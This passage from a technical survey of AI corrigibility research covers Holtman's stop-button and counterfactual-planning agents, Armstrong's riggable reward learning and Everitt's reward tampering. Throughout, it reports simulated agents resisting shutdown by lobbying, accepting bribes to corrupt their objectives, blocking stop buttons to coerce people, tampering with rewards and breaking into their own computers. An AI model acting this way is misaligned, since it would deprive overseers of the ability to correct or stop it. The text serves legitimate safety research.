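The proof compares two actions that are alike except that one corrupts the shutdown objective. It doesn't establish how large a side benefit would lead the agent to accept the corruption. In the simulations, a creature Holtman calls the Bribal Cat offers the agent new petrol cars in the third step to delete f_c. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then lobbies against the button press as the uncorrected agent did. At some levels of lobbying power, it foresees the deal and starts lobbying before the Cat arrives, to leave its altered successor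 in a better position.

A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raises the threshold to 5,006 cars. But an agent with a very large penalty will devote many resources to guarding its core against remote dangers such as giant meteorites. It is also easy to extort, because it will give two cars to anyone who threatens to alter its reward function, even if the threat is barely credible. No penalty helps against Holtman's Unstoppable Weasel, which chews through the wiring whatever the agent does. Shutdown behaviour can't be preserved in every possible world, so a proof has to restrict the worlds it covers.

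### What the proof assumes and how it works

The full reward function is the normal objective before the button press, the shutdown objective plus f_c in the time step of the press, and the shutdown objective alone afterwards. Holtman's proof needs three constraints.

- C1: if the core holds the full function, the normal objective or the shutdown objective, the action that the agent chooses leaves it there unchanged.
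- C2: a reward function gives the same events the same score whichever of the three the core holds.
- C3: the rest of the world behaves in the same way whichever of the three the core holds.

He also gives the agent a fixed rule to break ties in favor of actions that leave the reward function unchanged. Otherwise the agent might drift from one equivalent function to another.

After the time step in which the button is pressed, the full function is the shutdown objective. By C2 and C3, every term in the agent's calculation then matches the corresponding term for an agent that has only ever had the shutdown objective, so the two agents choose the same action. The agent also receives f_c in the time step of the press. Like Armstrong's compensatory reward, f_c is a fixed amount that doesn't change which option is best, and it brings the total value from that point on to V(N, x).

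For the time before the button press, Holtman writes out the agent's calculation as a tree of possible futures and stops each branch where people press the button. All rewards up to that point come from the normal objective, and the remaining value at the end of the branch is V(N, x), as the previous step showed. The tree therefore matches, term by term, the calculation of an agent that has only the normal objective, so the two agents again act alike.

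The agent's calculation contains an exact prediction of when the button will be pressed, and in some corner cases this prediction affects what the agent does. Holtman therefore warns that the common summary, that the agent believes nobody will press the button, isn't quite accurate.

C2 is easy to meet, and every reward function in the paper meets it. C3 can hold only approximately, because a reward function stored in a machine has physical effects. C1 is the most demanding, since it assumes the agent will keep its reward function in all the situations the proof covers. An agent that takes the Cat's six cars violates C1. The result therefore applies to what Holtman calls non-hostile worlds, where no attack or bribe is large enough to succeed.

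### Touching the button has to cost something

Holtman claims that his agent meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues, and a sixth that he added. He proves two of them, that the agent pursues the normal objective before the button is pressed and the shutdown objective afterward. He also relies on the physical design of the button to keep the agent from preventing or causing the press.

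A further simulation shows why. The agent can now press the button itself or permanently disable it, and either action changes the number of cars it makes in that step. The agent leaves the button alone if production would fall by 1%, is indifferent if production would stay the same, and presses or disables the button if production would rise by 1%. The correction removes the direct incentive to control the button, which comes from the button's effect on the agent's score. It does not reduce any indirect incentive, which comes from something else the agent would gain by touching the button. For the agent to reliably leave the button alone, pressing or disabling it therefore has to make the agent worse off.

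Holtman thinks designers can usually arrange this. In his example, a process inside the agent's core checks for a regular message permitting the agent to keep using the normal objective. A remote operations centre signs each message with a private key, and people press the button by telling the centre to stop sending the messages. Because the agent is motivated to preserve its reward function, it also protects the checking process. To disable the button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre for its key, and either would take a lot of resources. The normal objective could also include a penalty for any object entering a safety zone around the core, although the agent might find loopholes in the zone's definition.

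These measures depend on designers foreseeing what else the agent could gain. In the simulation, a 1% change in production was enough to reverse the agent's behaviour, and a more capable agent will find more uses for the parts around it. In his 2020 follow-up paper, Holtman lists the agent that takes the button apart for spare parts among the remaining concerns.

The gamble with the mechanical arm shows the same weakness. In Holtman's version, the agent can build the arm for free in the third step and then place a bet. If it wins, it makes 20 cars in that step instead of ten. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. An agent using the formula from Soares and colleagues takes the bet at every probability of winning that Holtman tested, starting at 30%. The agent with f_c refuses at 40%, is indifferent at 50% and accepts at 60%. Its correction starts from the state after the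 loss, so it judges the bet by its odds but ignores the arm. At even odds or better, it may therefore cause its own button press, which the requirements forbid. The uncorrected agent doesn't accept until 70%, because it would lose later petrol car sales if the button were pressed.

Holtman's remedy is again to make the arm use up physical resources. If the agent can make the same bet without the arm, it will then do so. But if a profitable bet can't be separated from pressing the button, the agent will still take it.

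### Equipment, sub-agents and a production line for nobody

The shutdown objective is safe in the agent's core, but the equipment for carrying it out is in the outside world, where f_c gives no protection. If the agent loses the ability to build electric cars, it earns less after a press, but V(S, x), the amount that the correction subtracts, also falls, and the two losses cancel out.

In the simulation, a process will disable electric production in the tenth step unless the agent prevents it in the third, at the cost of one car. The uncorrected agent pays, because it expects to need electric production later. The agent with f_c doesn't, so after the press it builds electric cars for three steps and then nothing. Holtman therefore adds a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for shutdown behaviour to be at least minimally successful. He implements it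 with a penalty, g_c, inside the normal objective:

g_c = −10,000 if V(S, x) < τ, and 0 otherwise.

With τ set at 5 points, the agent now gives up the car and keeps its electric production. This threshold is only half of what one step of electric production earns, so it guarantees very little beyond the ability to do something useful after a button press.

In an online exchange, a reader objected that g_c brings back an incentive to press the button. Holtman replied that the penalty protects the actuators and has nothing to do with the button. The penalty is part of the normal objective, and f_c uses the value of that whole objective, so the agent can't escape the penalty by moving the button press. The proof also covers the agent with g_c, but whether the agent can keep its equipment working still depends on conditions in the world.

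The same penalty can also keep the agent from building a sub-agent that never stops. Suppose the agent can build a second petrol line and choose, at equal cost, between a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal and one that never stops. With f_c alone, the agent is indifferent between them. After the press, an unstoppable line would lose 20 points in every step, which outweighs the 10 that the main line could earn from electric cars. V(S, x) would then fall below the threshold, so with g_c the agent builds the line that it can stop. It still sends the stop signal only after the press, and since the signal takes a step to arrive, the second line makes another ten petrol cars.

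Holtman also tried including only 90% of f_c. The agent then gives some weight to what happens after the press when it makes earlier decisions, and it too builds the line that it can stop. But it loses about 9 of its 173 points if the button is pressed, and it lobbies a little to delay the press.

Neither method helps if the sub-agent makes only petrol engines. The shutdown objective counts finished cars, so the agent is not penalised for an unstoppable engine plant. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of their sub-agents anyway, because they will often be unsure which sub-goals they will need to pursue next. He assumes without proof that this motive is strong enough to meet the requirement about sub-agents. The assumption looks weak for this agent. It plans as if the normal objective will apply for ever, so the possibility of a future button press gives it no reason to want sub-agents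 it can redirect.

As additional safeguards, Holtman suggests that society could make sure components with a built-in stop function are always the cheapest on the market, or that the objective could penalise any sub-agent that the agent cannot stop. The penalty requires a definition of what counts as the agent's sub-agent and what counts as stopping it. Holtman illustrates the difficulty with a hobby club that the agent founded and subsidises, where people build petrol engines for fun. After someone presses the stop button, the agent will probably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear whether the agent may close the club or must stop the members from starting another with their own money.

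Planning as if no one will ever press the button also wastes resources. The agent can give up one step of production to build a line that makes 20 petrol cars per step. If the chance comes in the sixth step, just before the press, it builds the line and never uses it. The agent knows when people will press the button, but through V(N, x) it still gets credit for all the cars the line would have made. Holtman offers no fix for this and counts it among the method's drawbacks.

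### Virtual self-sabotage

Holtman found the strangest failure while working on his proof. He couldn't complete it without C3, the constraint that the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the core holds, so he asked whether an agent could gain by making C3 false. It can, by building a device that reads the core and stops electric car production if it finds the pure shutdown objective there.

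In reality the device never goes off, because after the press the core still holds the full reward function, which acts like the shutdown objective but isn't identical to it. To calculate V(S, x), however, the agent models a world whose core holds the pure shutdown objective, and in that world the device halts production. This reduces the subtracted amount from 86.5 to 0 and doubles the correction to 173, while the agent still earns 86.5 from electric cars. A press is therefore worth about 259 points instead of 173. In the simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an early press.

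One way to prevent this is to shield the core and surround it with noise generators, so that no detector can distinguish the reward functions. Holtman finds this unsatisfying because an imperfect agent might build a detector that works only under its own mistaken model of physics and still expect the extra reward.

The revised term, f_cT, changes the imagined worlds instead. The core holds the full reward function in both, but the agent treats that function as the normal objective in one and as the shutdown objective in the other. A detector therefore finds the same function in the core in every world and has no difference to react to. Holtman proved that the agent then behaves as required before and after the press without C2 or C3, needing only a version of C1.

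The revision may weaken the protection of the shutdown objective, though. Under f_c, the agent lost by corrupting that objective because the correction subtracted what an intact shutdown agent would earn. The formula for f_cT uses whatever function the core holds, so corruption seems to lower the subtracted amount along with the real earnings. Holtman proved that the agent has a motive to protect the objective only for f_c, and he says the behaviour of the f_cT agent when it can lose its reward function is not well understood.

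### What learns in this design

The simulated agent knows its world perfectly, but Holtman argues that the proofs also hold for an agent whose world model improves with experience, as long as the model is consistent enough at each moment to satisfy C2. Such an agent should also give lower scores to outcomes it is unsure of. Otherwise it will seek high scores that result from errors in its own model.

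The designer writes both the normal and the shutdown objective before switching the agent on, so the agent doesn't learn either one. Holtman regards defining a safe full shutdown as an unsolved problem in itself. He would prefer a shutdown objective that makes the agent quickly accept a new normal objective from authorised people, which his later designs do through an input terminal. The proof assumes little about the normal objective's content, so a value learner could in effect supply it. As with Armstrong's compensatory reward, the agent's confidence in that objective doesn't affect whether it accepts a press of the shutdown button.

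Holtman suggests using the layer as an emergency stop for learning agents. An agent whose objective rewards accepting feedback will take corrections without anyone replacing that objective. But it may manipulate the people who correct it, and some corrections might make it less willing to accept later ones. If its learned values drifted far from human values, people could still use the button.

In the discussion under *New paper*, his announcement of the paper, Holtman distinguished "button-corrigibility" from "preference-learner-corrigibility" and called them independent, complementary layers of safety. His main worry about a preference learner was that it might find people's preferences easier to model after making everyone addicted to a drug. A button that the agent doesn't resist would let people intervene.

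The layer itself, like Armstrong's compensation, gives the agent no motive to learn about human values. If the agent notices that people are planning to press the button, it gains nothing by finding out why, and Holtman says the approach can even be said to imply "the opposite of learning" on such topics. Any incentive to learn people's reasons has to come from the normal objective.

A commenter in the same discussion doubted that designers could add the layer to a trained system, because training doesn't let them choose exactly which objective a model ends up with, and they may not understand the finished model well enough to modify it. Holtman agreed that training could lose part of the layer, and said he would rather add it to the finished agent by transforming its software. This is easy for the agents in his paper, which search through possible actions and score their outcomes. He didn't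 know whether anyone could do it for a neural network.

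## Counterfactual planning with the button left out of the model

Holtman's correction term makes an agent indifferent to its button by making up for the utility it would lose if the button were pressed. His next design produces the same indifference without a correction term. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), the agent learns a model of the world and then plans in a deliberately inaccurate copy of it. The agent finds the best action in the copy and performs it in reality. If pressing the button has no effect on the agent in the copy, the agent can't improve its plans by preventing a press.

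### Two diagrams for one agent

Holtman introduces the idea with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers. A diagram of the game has a node for each die and one for the total, with arrows from the dice to the total. If someone edits the diagram so that the red die has a six on every side, it describes a game that nobody is playing, but one can still use it for exact calculations.

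Counterfactual planning makes this kind of edit to an agent's model of its environment. Holtman draws two diagrams for each agent. One shows the learning world, the environment in which the agent really acts and gathers observations. It has nodes at each time step for the state of the environment, the agent's action and the agent's record of past observations. Each entry in the record lists a state, the action the agent took there and the state that followed. A learning algorithm uses this record to produce a function L, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

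The planning world is the model inside the agent in which it evaluates plans. Its diagram starts from the present state, uses L to predict what follows and adds a node for the reward at each step. One line connects the two diagrams:

π(o, s) = π*(s).

Here o is the record and s is the present state. The real agent chooses its actions by the policy π, and π* is the policy with the highest expected reward in the planning world. At every time step, the agent builds a new planning world from its latest record, computes π* for that world and takes the first action π* prescribes.

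Holtman calls an agent a factual planner if its planning world has the same structure as its learning world. To get a counterfactual planner, the designer changes the structure of the planning world without changing how the agent learns. In Holtman's simplest example, the planning world ends after a fixed number of steps, although the agent will go on acting indefinitely. That agent never starts an investment whose returns would come only after its planning world ends.

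The diagrams also provide a test for indifference. Holtman counts an agent as indifferent to a node if changing the node's value never changes the highest reward the agent can expect in its planning world. This is always so if no chain of arrows leads from one of the agent's decisions, through the node, to a reward. He calls such a chain a path to value. A designer who wants the agent to be indifferent to an event deletes or reroutes arrows until no path to value passes through it. Deleting all the rewards would always achieve this, but then the agent would do nothing useful.

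The test doesn't detect indifference that comes from amounts cancelling out. In 2020, Holtman drew a single diagram of his agent with the compensating payment and found that it described the agent without the payment equally well. Both agents have a path to value through the change of objective, and the diagram can't show that the amounts along this path cancel in the agent with the payment. He found a workable notation only after he gave up the payments and used two diagrams.

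### A press that the plan ignores

The stop-button agent's learning world has an extra node at each step for a mode, which is either "go" or "stop". In "go" mode, the agent performs the action it found in the planning world. When someone presses the button, the mode changes permanently to "stop" and the agent does nothing. A more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown routine instead. The planning world has no mode, so the agent in it keeps working after a press.

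Suppose the agent makes 10 paperclips per step, has ten steps left and foresees that someone will press the button after the fourth. It could prevent the press by giving up one step of production. A factual planner compares 40 paperclips with 90 and prevents the press. The stop-button agent compares 100 with 90 and doesn't prevent it. It also has no direct reason to cause a press. The mechanical arm that presses the button whenever a coin lands tails doesn't benefit it, because the press doesn't change its plan and tails is still worth 0.

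As with compensation, the agent's confidence in its objective doesn't affect whether it accepts a button press, so the problem of fully updated deference doesn't arise. In his 2020 paper, Holtman contrasted this with Stuart Russell's proposal that agents should defer out of uncertainty. He wrote that his own agent is fully certain of its objective and that its attitude resembles "bureaucratic blindness" more than humility. He compared it to civil servants who keep awarding solar panel subsidies until a new policy takes effect, even though they know that the policy is coming and that the subsidies don't work. Companies do something similar when they treat cancellation as out of scope in a project's list of risks, so the project team doesn't put resources into lobbying management to keep the project alive.

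The button has to work only by changing what the agent does. L predicts what follows from a state and an action, and a stopped agent takes no action, so L can correctly attribute the lost production to the agent's inactivity. If the button also cut the factory's power, L would learn that production ends after a press whatever the agent does. The loss would then appear in the planning world, and the agent would have a direct reason to prevent it.

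Holtman adds two automatic limits, which the planning world also leaves out. One stops the agent after a set running time, in case people can no longer stop it themselves. The other stops it when the total reward it expects in the planning world exceeds a threshold. Holtman treats this total as a measure of the agent's power, whether that power comes from intelligence or resources, and wants the agent to stop before a sudden rise in power overwhelms the people overseeing it.

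Holtman argues that expecting an intelligent agent to notice that such limits reduce its reward, and to remove them, conflates the agent in the planning world with the agent in the learning world. Only the planning-world agent pursues the reward function, and nothing in its world stops it. The learning-world agent copies the planning-world agent's actions.

### The terminal and the paperclips

A stop button lets people end the agent's work but not redirect it. Holtman therefore designs a second agent with an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function while it runs. In his example, the owners want the agent to maximise human happiness but can't define happiness, so they start with a reward function that counts smiling people. When the agent exploits an obvious loophole, they upload a version that leaves out anyone on drugs that make them smile.

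The terminal gives a factual planner a reason to enter a reward function of its own. Suppose the present function counts the paperclips made in each step, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a function that awards 10^10,000 points per step whatever happens. The two planners score these actions as follows.

| | Make 10 paperclips | Enter the new function |
|---|---|---|
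| Factual planner | 10 now, at most 10 in the next step | 0 now, 10^10,000 in the next step |
| Counterfactual planner | 10 now, at most 10 in the next step | 0 now, at most 10 in the next step |

The factual planner enters the new function. If people guard the terminal and the planner has only a 1% chance of getting past them, the attempt still has an expected value of 10^9,998 points, so it will start a fight with them. In 2020, Holtman had considered penalties for manipulating people, but an agent with so much to gain would be highly motivated to find loopholes in them.

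In the factual planning world, the agent's action can affect its rewards by changing the state of the world and, through it, the terminal's later signals. In the counterfactual planning world, the terminal's present signal sets the reward function for every step. Later signals exist there but don't affect any reward, so entering the new function would lose the agent 10 paperclips without increasing its reward.

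When people upload a new function, the agent adopts it in the next step, because its next planning world starts from the new signal. It doesn't judge whether the new function is an improvement. In the 2020 version of the car factory, people might switch the agent from petrol to electric cars and later change their minds, despite the risk to the climate. The agent would go back to making petrol cars without objecting. Holtman points out that the design makes the agent safer but doesn't make the whole world safe.

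Like compensation, this design gives the agent no reason to ask people what they will upload next, because it gains nothing by finding out. To add value learning, Holtman suggests estimating a person's reward function from what the person does, then using that estimate as the reward function in the planning world or as one term of it.

### The same behaviour as the compensated agent

Holtman's 2020 agent has the same kind of terminal but relies on the compensating reward, which it receives whenever people replace its reward function. As with the button, this compensation restores the agent's expected total reward to what it would have been without the change. The agent's best action is therefore the one that would be best if its current reward function never changed. Holtman proved this by induction on the number of steps left.

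The counterfactual planner finds the same action directly by scoring the whole future with the current reward function. In 2021, Holtman stated that the two agents behave identically. He had made a similar point in 2020, when he noted without proof that the compensated agent would act the same if it stopped learning to predict the terminal and assumed that the signal would never change.

In the counterfactual version, readers can see the agent's indifference in the diagram without a long proof. This version also subtracts nothing from the agent's score, so it avoids the virtual self-sabotage that Holtman found in his first design, where the agent gained by lowering a subtracted amount.

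In both versions, the agent is indifferent to the terminal's later signals from the moment someone switches the agent on, even if it knows almost nothing about the world. This is because the indifference depends only on how the agent calculates. Most safety properties of learning agents don't hold from the start. For example, a robot that loses points for breaking vases can still break some before it has learned which movements break them.

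Because the two agents behave alike, the counterfactual planner also has the older design's faults. It invests in machinery that the next update will make useless, and it neglects equipment that only a later reward function would need. To correct the neglect, Holtman in 2020 extended the penalty he had used for lost electric car production. The designer lists many reward functions that people might upload, and the agent loses points if it can no longer do well under one of them. People can adjust these penalties through the terminal, but the method preserves only the abilities that the listed reward functions require.

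### Indirect reasons to control the button

Leaving the button's effect out of the plan removes the direct incentive to control it, but indirect incentives remain. Holtman's main example is coercion. An agent that makes paperclips might plan to threaten people with death unless they help it. The people in its planning world are modelled on real people, who might press the stop button instead of obeying. The button wouldn't stop the agent in the planning world, but the threat works better if people can't reach it. The best plan may therefore begin by blocking access to the button, and the agent will then do the same in reality.

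Holtman proposes that the people and automated systems overseeing the agent watch for this move and press the button before the agent can block it. If the agent expects them always to press it in time, it has no reason to try. If it expects a good chance of success, the expected gain may be so large that the limit on its power stops it before it takes the first step. Otherwise, Holtman concedes, the agent is unsafe. This defence depends on the overseers being faster than the agent and on the agent knowing it, so it is weakest against the most capable agents. The power limit helps only if someone has set the threshold below what the agent would gain from successful coercion.

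The terminal can also be useful to the agent as a physical object. The agent is indifferent to the signal that its computer receives, but the terminal's metal and electronics can still affect the value it computes, so it might use them as spare parts or turn them into paperclips. Holtman proposes placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a steady supply of parts and scrap metal closer by, so that dismantling the terminal always takes more effort than using the supply. This works only if the learned model reflects the difference in effort, and Holtman advises making such measures easy for the agent to recognise. The supply also has to last, because an agent that turns metal into paperclips without limit will have a reason to take the terminal's metal once it has used up everything nearer.

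The computer that runs the agent faces a similar danger. In practice, the reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips and sends the count to the computer, and the agent may find it easier to fake the count than to make paperclips. If it breaks into the computer to do so, it may wreck the stop mechanism in the process.

Holtman first caps the reward for each step, for example at 5,000 paperclips. If each point is worth a tenth less for every step of delay, as in the car factory, no plan can be worth more than 50,000 points. He also surrounds the computer with sensors and penalises the agent whenever they detect an intruder. If the penalty is 200 times the value of the best possible plan, or 10 million points, a break-in with a 99% chance of going unnoticed still loses the agent 100,000 points on average, twice the most it could gain.

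Holtman suggests a decoy as an alternative to a very large penalty, which would again lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to guarding its computer. The decoy is a button that earns the agent a large reward when pressed. It has its own sensors, but the penalty for setting them off is smaller. An agent that finds an easy way past the sensors will use it on the decoy first. Pressing the button then shuts down the real agent, which had no reason to disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand because its plan didn't include being shut down. This assumes that the agent has limited resources and can't attack the decoy and the computer at the same time.

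In 2020, Holtman also described an indirect incentive that one safety measure, a penalty for uncertain predictions, can create. The penalty discourages the agent from gambling and encourages it to gather information, but it also gives the agent a reason to pressure people into becoming more predictable. The agent does not pressure them over their use of the terminal, but it may do so over everything else that affects its work, to a degree that could be incompatible with human freedom or dignity. As a remedy, Holtman proposes using the terminal to weaken the penalty.

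### Accidental errors in the model

The designer deliberately makes the planning world wrong in one respect, and learning may make it wrong in others. Holtman gives the example of an agent that paints pink polka dots on one of its robots and drives it into the building that houses the agent's computer. The agent has no data on how the intruder sensors respond to such a robot, and its model wrongly predicts only a 0.027% chance per step that they will detect it. The 10-million-point penalty for detection therefore lowers the expected score by only 2,700 points per step, so the agent goes ahead. The robot's tampering corrupts the software that makes the agent indifferent to the terminal, and the factory later explodes.

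Holtman considers this error unlikely, because predicting whether radar will detect a robot in an empty room is fairly easy. Designers could also test for it in simulations. He worries more about a change to the factory's equipment that starts a slow runaway process the model doesn't foresee, and about agents that work directly with people, since the people and agents learn from each other.

A different kind of error could undo the counterfactual edit. L should predict what happens when the agent takes a given action, but the agent may also learn how its own computer works, perhaps by reading the design documents online. Holtman describes a faulty model in which the agent's machines move according to a simulation of that computer instead of the action being considered. If the simulation included the stop mechanism and could override the action, pressing the button would halt production in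 the planning world, so the agent would have a direct reason to prevent the press.

Holtman rules out such models by requiring L to be accurate for every combination of state and action, not only for those in the agent's record. Matching the record doesn't guarantee this, since a giant lookup table of past observations would match it perfectly. He expects the agent to learn the right model in most cases if it prefers simpler models and has a large record that includes random actions.

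An agent takes no action after its stop button is pressed, so the record has no examples of what happens when it keeps working, yet the plan depends on that information. Holtman notices the same difficulty in another of his designs, a system that answers questions about the future. It plans for a world in which everyone sees a blank screen, which never happens in reality. He suggests learning from similar cases, such as times when people received an answer to an unrelated question. A stop-button agent would similarly have to guess what happens in a factory that keeps running after a press.

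Random actions can help fill gaps in the record, but one might damage the stop mechanism, so Holtman switches them off whenever the sensors around the computer detect an intruder. He doesn't claim that any of these measures eliminates the risk, and he recommends several independent safeguards so that they are unlikely to fail together. He compares the designer to a bridge engineer who divides the rated strength of steel by three. That margin covers both measurable variation in the steel and dangers that nobody can calculate, such as vibrations that build up between the wind, the traffic and the deck.

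The method is easiest to use in a system that learns a model first and then plans with it, because the designer can edit the planning world without interpreting L. Systems that learn directly which actions earn rewards have no separate model to edit. Holtman writes that a designer could in principle train such a system by rewarding it for every action that matches a counterfactual planner's, but the training might take impractically long.

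### People whose terminal doesn't work

In the counterfactual planning world, people upload a new reward function and the agent ignores it. Holtman tested the consequences in a second version of the car factory. In this version, if the factory is still making petrol cars three steps after people update the reward function, they conclude that something is broken and attack the factory to disable the machines that make those cars. The attack doesn't happen in reality because the terminal works, but the agent plans as if the terminal didn't work, so it expects an attack and has a reason to delay it by lobbying.

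The agent doesn't lobby in reality when its lobbying power is 0.3 or less, meaning that one lobbying action delays people by at most 0.3 steps. From 0.4 to 0.8 it lobbies before the update, so real people correct it later than they otherwise would. From 1.0 upwards it again doesn't lobby. The plans Holtman recorded suggest that a strong agent expects to be able to hold off the attack by lobbying after the update, while an agent of moderate strength has to start earlier. The strong agent's planned lobbying never happens, because by then the real agent has switched to electric cars.

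Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer becomes more reliable as the agent grows more powerful. But the powerful agent leaves people alone before the update only because it expects to manage them afterwards. At a power of 5.0, the people in its plan never attack. The result also comes from a single toy world where lobbying is the only way to influence people. Other forms of influence might be worth using early, however powerful the agent is.

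In 2021, Holtman also considered editing the people in the planning world. This requires a model that designers can read, such as a list of physical objects and their positions, rather than a network they can't interpret. Designers could give the people in the plan powerful weapons or allies that real people don't have, which would discourage most agents from starting a fight over resources. Holtman warns that the same edit may make a fight more likely with the terminal agent. The people in its plan are likely to attack it anyway, and a stronger enemy gives it more reason to attack first.

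The designer could instead remove some of people's real weapons from the planning world, so that people are more likely to win any real fight with the agent. Holtman says this is easier to combine with the terminal, and that an emergency stop button on the terminal already works as a weapon that the agent can't see. But an agent that underestimates its opponents is more likely to start a fight.

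## Learning a reward that the agent cannot steer

Holtman's counterfactual planner leaves the effects of a button or terminal out of its planning world. Other designs apply a counterfactual to how the agent learns its goal. These designs are meant to let an agent learn what people want while it works, without giving it a reason to steer what it learns towards a goal that is easier to achieve. Armstrong had called this kind of interference motivated value selection.

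In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Such an agent can also optimise the feedback people give it. The paper defines two properties of a learning process, one stronger than the other, that limit how the agent can influence it.

### Asking a parent about a career

The running example is a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names. The banking goal is easier to satisfy, so it is worth 10 points and the medical goal is worth 1. Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what it already believes about its parents.

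Suppose the child knows that its parents agree, but not which career they favour. Asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. The right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's history of actions and observations matters only as evidence about that environment:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

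Here R is a reward function, h is the history, and μ runs over the possible environments.

Now suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It then chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable. A process is unriggable if no policy can change the reward function that the agent expects to end up with on average. After a complete history h, that average is

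e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) · R,

and its expected value must be the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child has a 50% chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so it can't rig the process. But the child can still influence the process, because its choice of parent decides the goal whenever the parents disagree. A commenter on Armstrong's comparison of this work with a related paper used the language of medical trials to explain that the agent's choice has no average effect on the goal in an unriggable process, and no effect in any individual case in an uninfluenceable one.

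New information can also turn an unriggable process into a riggable one. If someone tells the child that its mother favours banking and its father medicine, the chances are no longer 50% and the child can pick its goal. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that an uninfluenceable process stays uninfluenceable given extra information. Armstrong's 2015 condition guarded against the same problem by requiring the balance to hold given any fact.

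An unriggable process can still go badly wrong, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent earns a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that the agent will be rewarded for a White win and a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a Black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

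Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process, over a large enough set of environments, that leads to the same optimal behaviour. In the career example with four equally likely combinations, the construction assigns these goals:

- 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor, if both parents say "banker";
- 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker, if both say "doctor";
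- an equal mixture of the two, if they disagree.

When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the goals for those two cases average to the banking goal, so the agent behaves as before. But the theorem doesn't make that behaviour desirable, because neither parent proposed a goal of 1.5 parts banking minus half a part medicine.

### What a riggable learner gives up

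A riggable learner may accept a loss under every goal it could have. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because it then becomes a banker and scores 10 − 1 = 9, whereas asking its father and becoming a doctor would score 1. Yet asking the father would have been better under both the banking goal and the medical goal.

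Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does it. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does it. The relabelling changes only which reward functions the process leads to, not the structure of the process. A riggable learner may therefore behave well, but only because of the particular reward functions it is choosing between.

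### The goal that people would have named

A designer can make a learning process uninfluenceable by tying the goal to what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently, as in Armstrong's stratified indifference. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing about the correct reward by doing so.

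The general method needs a default policy π, which the designer chooses in advance. For each possible environment μ, the agent works out which histories π would produce there and which reward function the original learning rule would derive from each of them:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h).

This makes the goal a fact about the environment, and the agent can learn about the environment in any way, without having to follow π itself.

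The researchers tested the method on a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The father stands nearby and the mother further away. The money gives a banker a reward of 10, the stethoscope gives a doctor a reward of 1, and each move subtracts 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the right goal is whatever she would say. Until the ordinary learner asks a parent, it gives each goal a probability of one half, even if it can predict the answer.

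| What the agent knows | Ordinary learner | Its own estimate | True score | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once, for 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once, for 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her, for 5.0 |

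When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoids asking, like the agent in Armstrong's story of cake and death. In the last row, the learner asks the nearer parent, who is wrong half the time, and overestimates its score by more than a factor of two.

The counterfactual learner does well here because the designer has declared the mother's answers correct. The designer has to settle in advance whose answers count, what counts as asking, and which default policy leaves those answers undistorted. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. People want an agent to be correctable because they expect to have left something out, so this is a serious restriction.

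### Keeping the present reward function

An agent can also lose its motive for steering its reward if it judges every plan by the reward function it has now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this approach with uninfluenceable learning in a gridworld. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two stored numbers set what it earns for each. Its user wants diamonds, but the numbers initially reward rocks. The agent can change either number by stepping on a tile, and the user corrects both if the agent passes by. A standard reinforcement learner, which maximises whatever reward it receives, sets both numbers to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

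Current-reward optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, removes that incentive. At step k, the agent predicts the future states S_t and scores all of them by its present reward function Θ_k:

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over future steps t.

Changing the numbers can't raise this score directly. But the agent's reward function may still change later, which would change its behaviour too, so the designer has to decide whether the agent takes this into account when it plans.

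An agent that considers future changes expects its later self to pursue whatever reward function it has by then. It avoids the user, who would correct its reward function from rocks to diamonds, so that it will keep gathering rocks. An agent that ignores future changes plans as if it will always pursue its present function, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Holtman's agent with an input terminal also ignores future changes. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

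They use causal diagrams to check for remaining incentives, with much the same test as Holtman's path to value. For the agent that ignores changes, no such path passes through the later reward functions if the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and if the score at each step depends only on the state of the world. If other parties can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Holtman's device for reading the agent's core relied on the same kind of leak.

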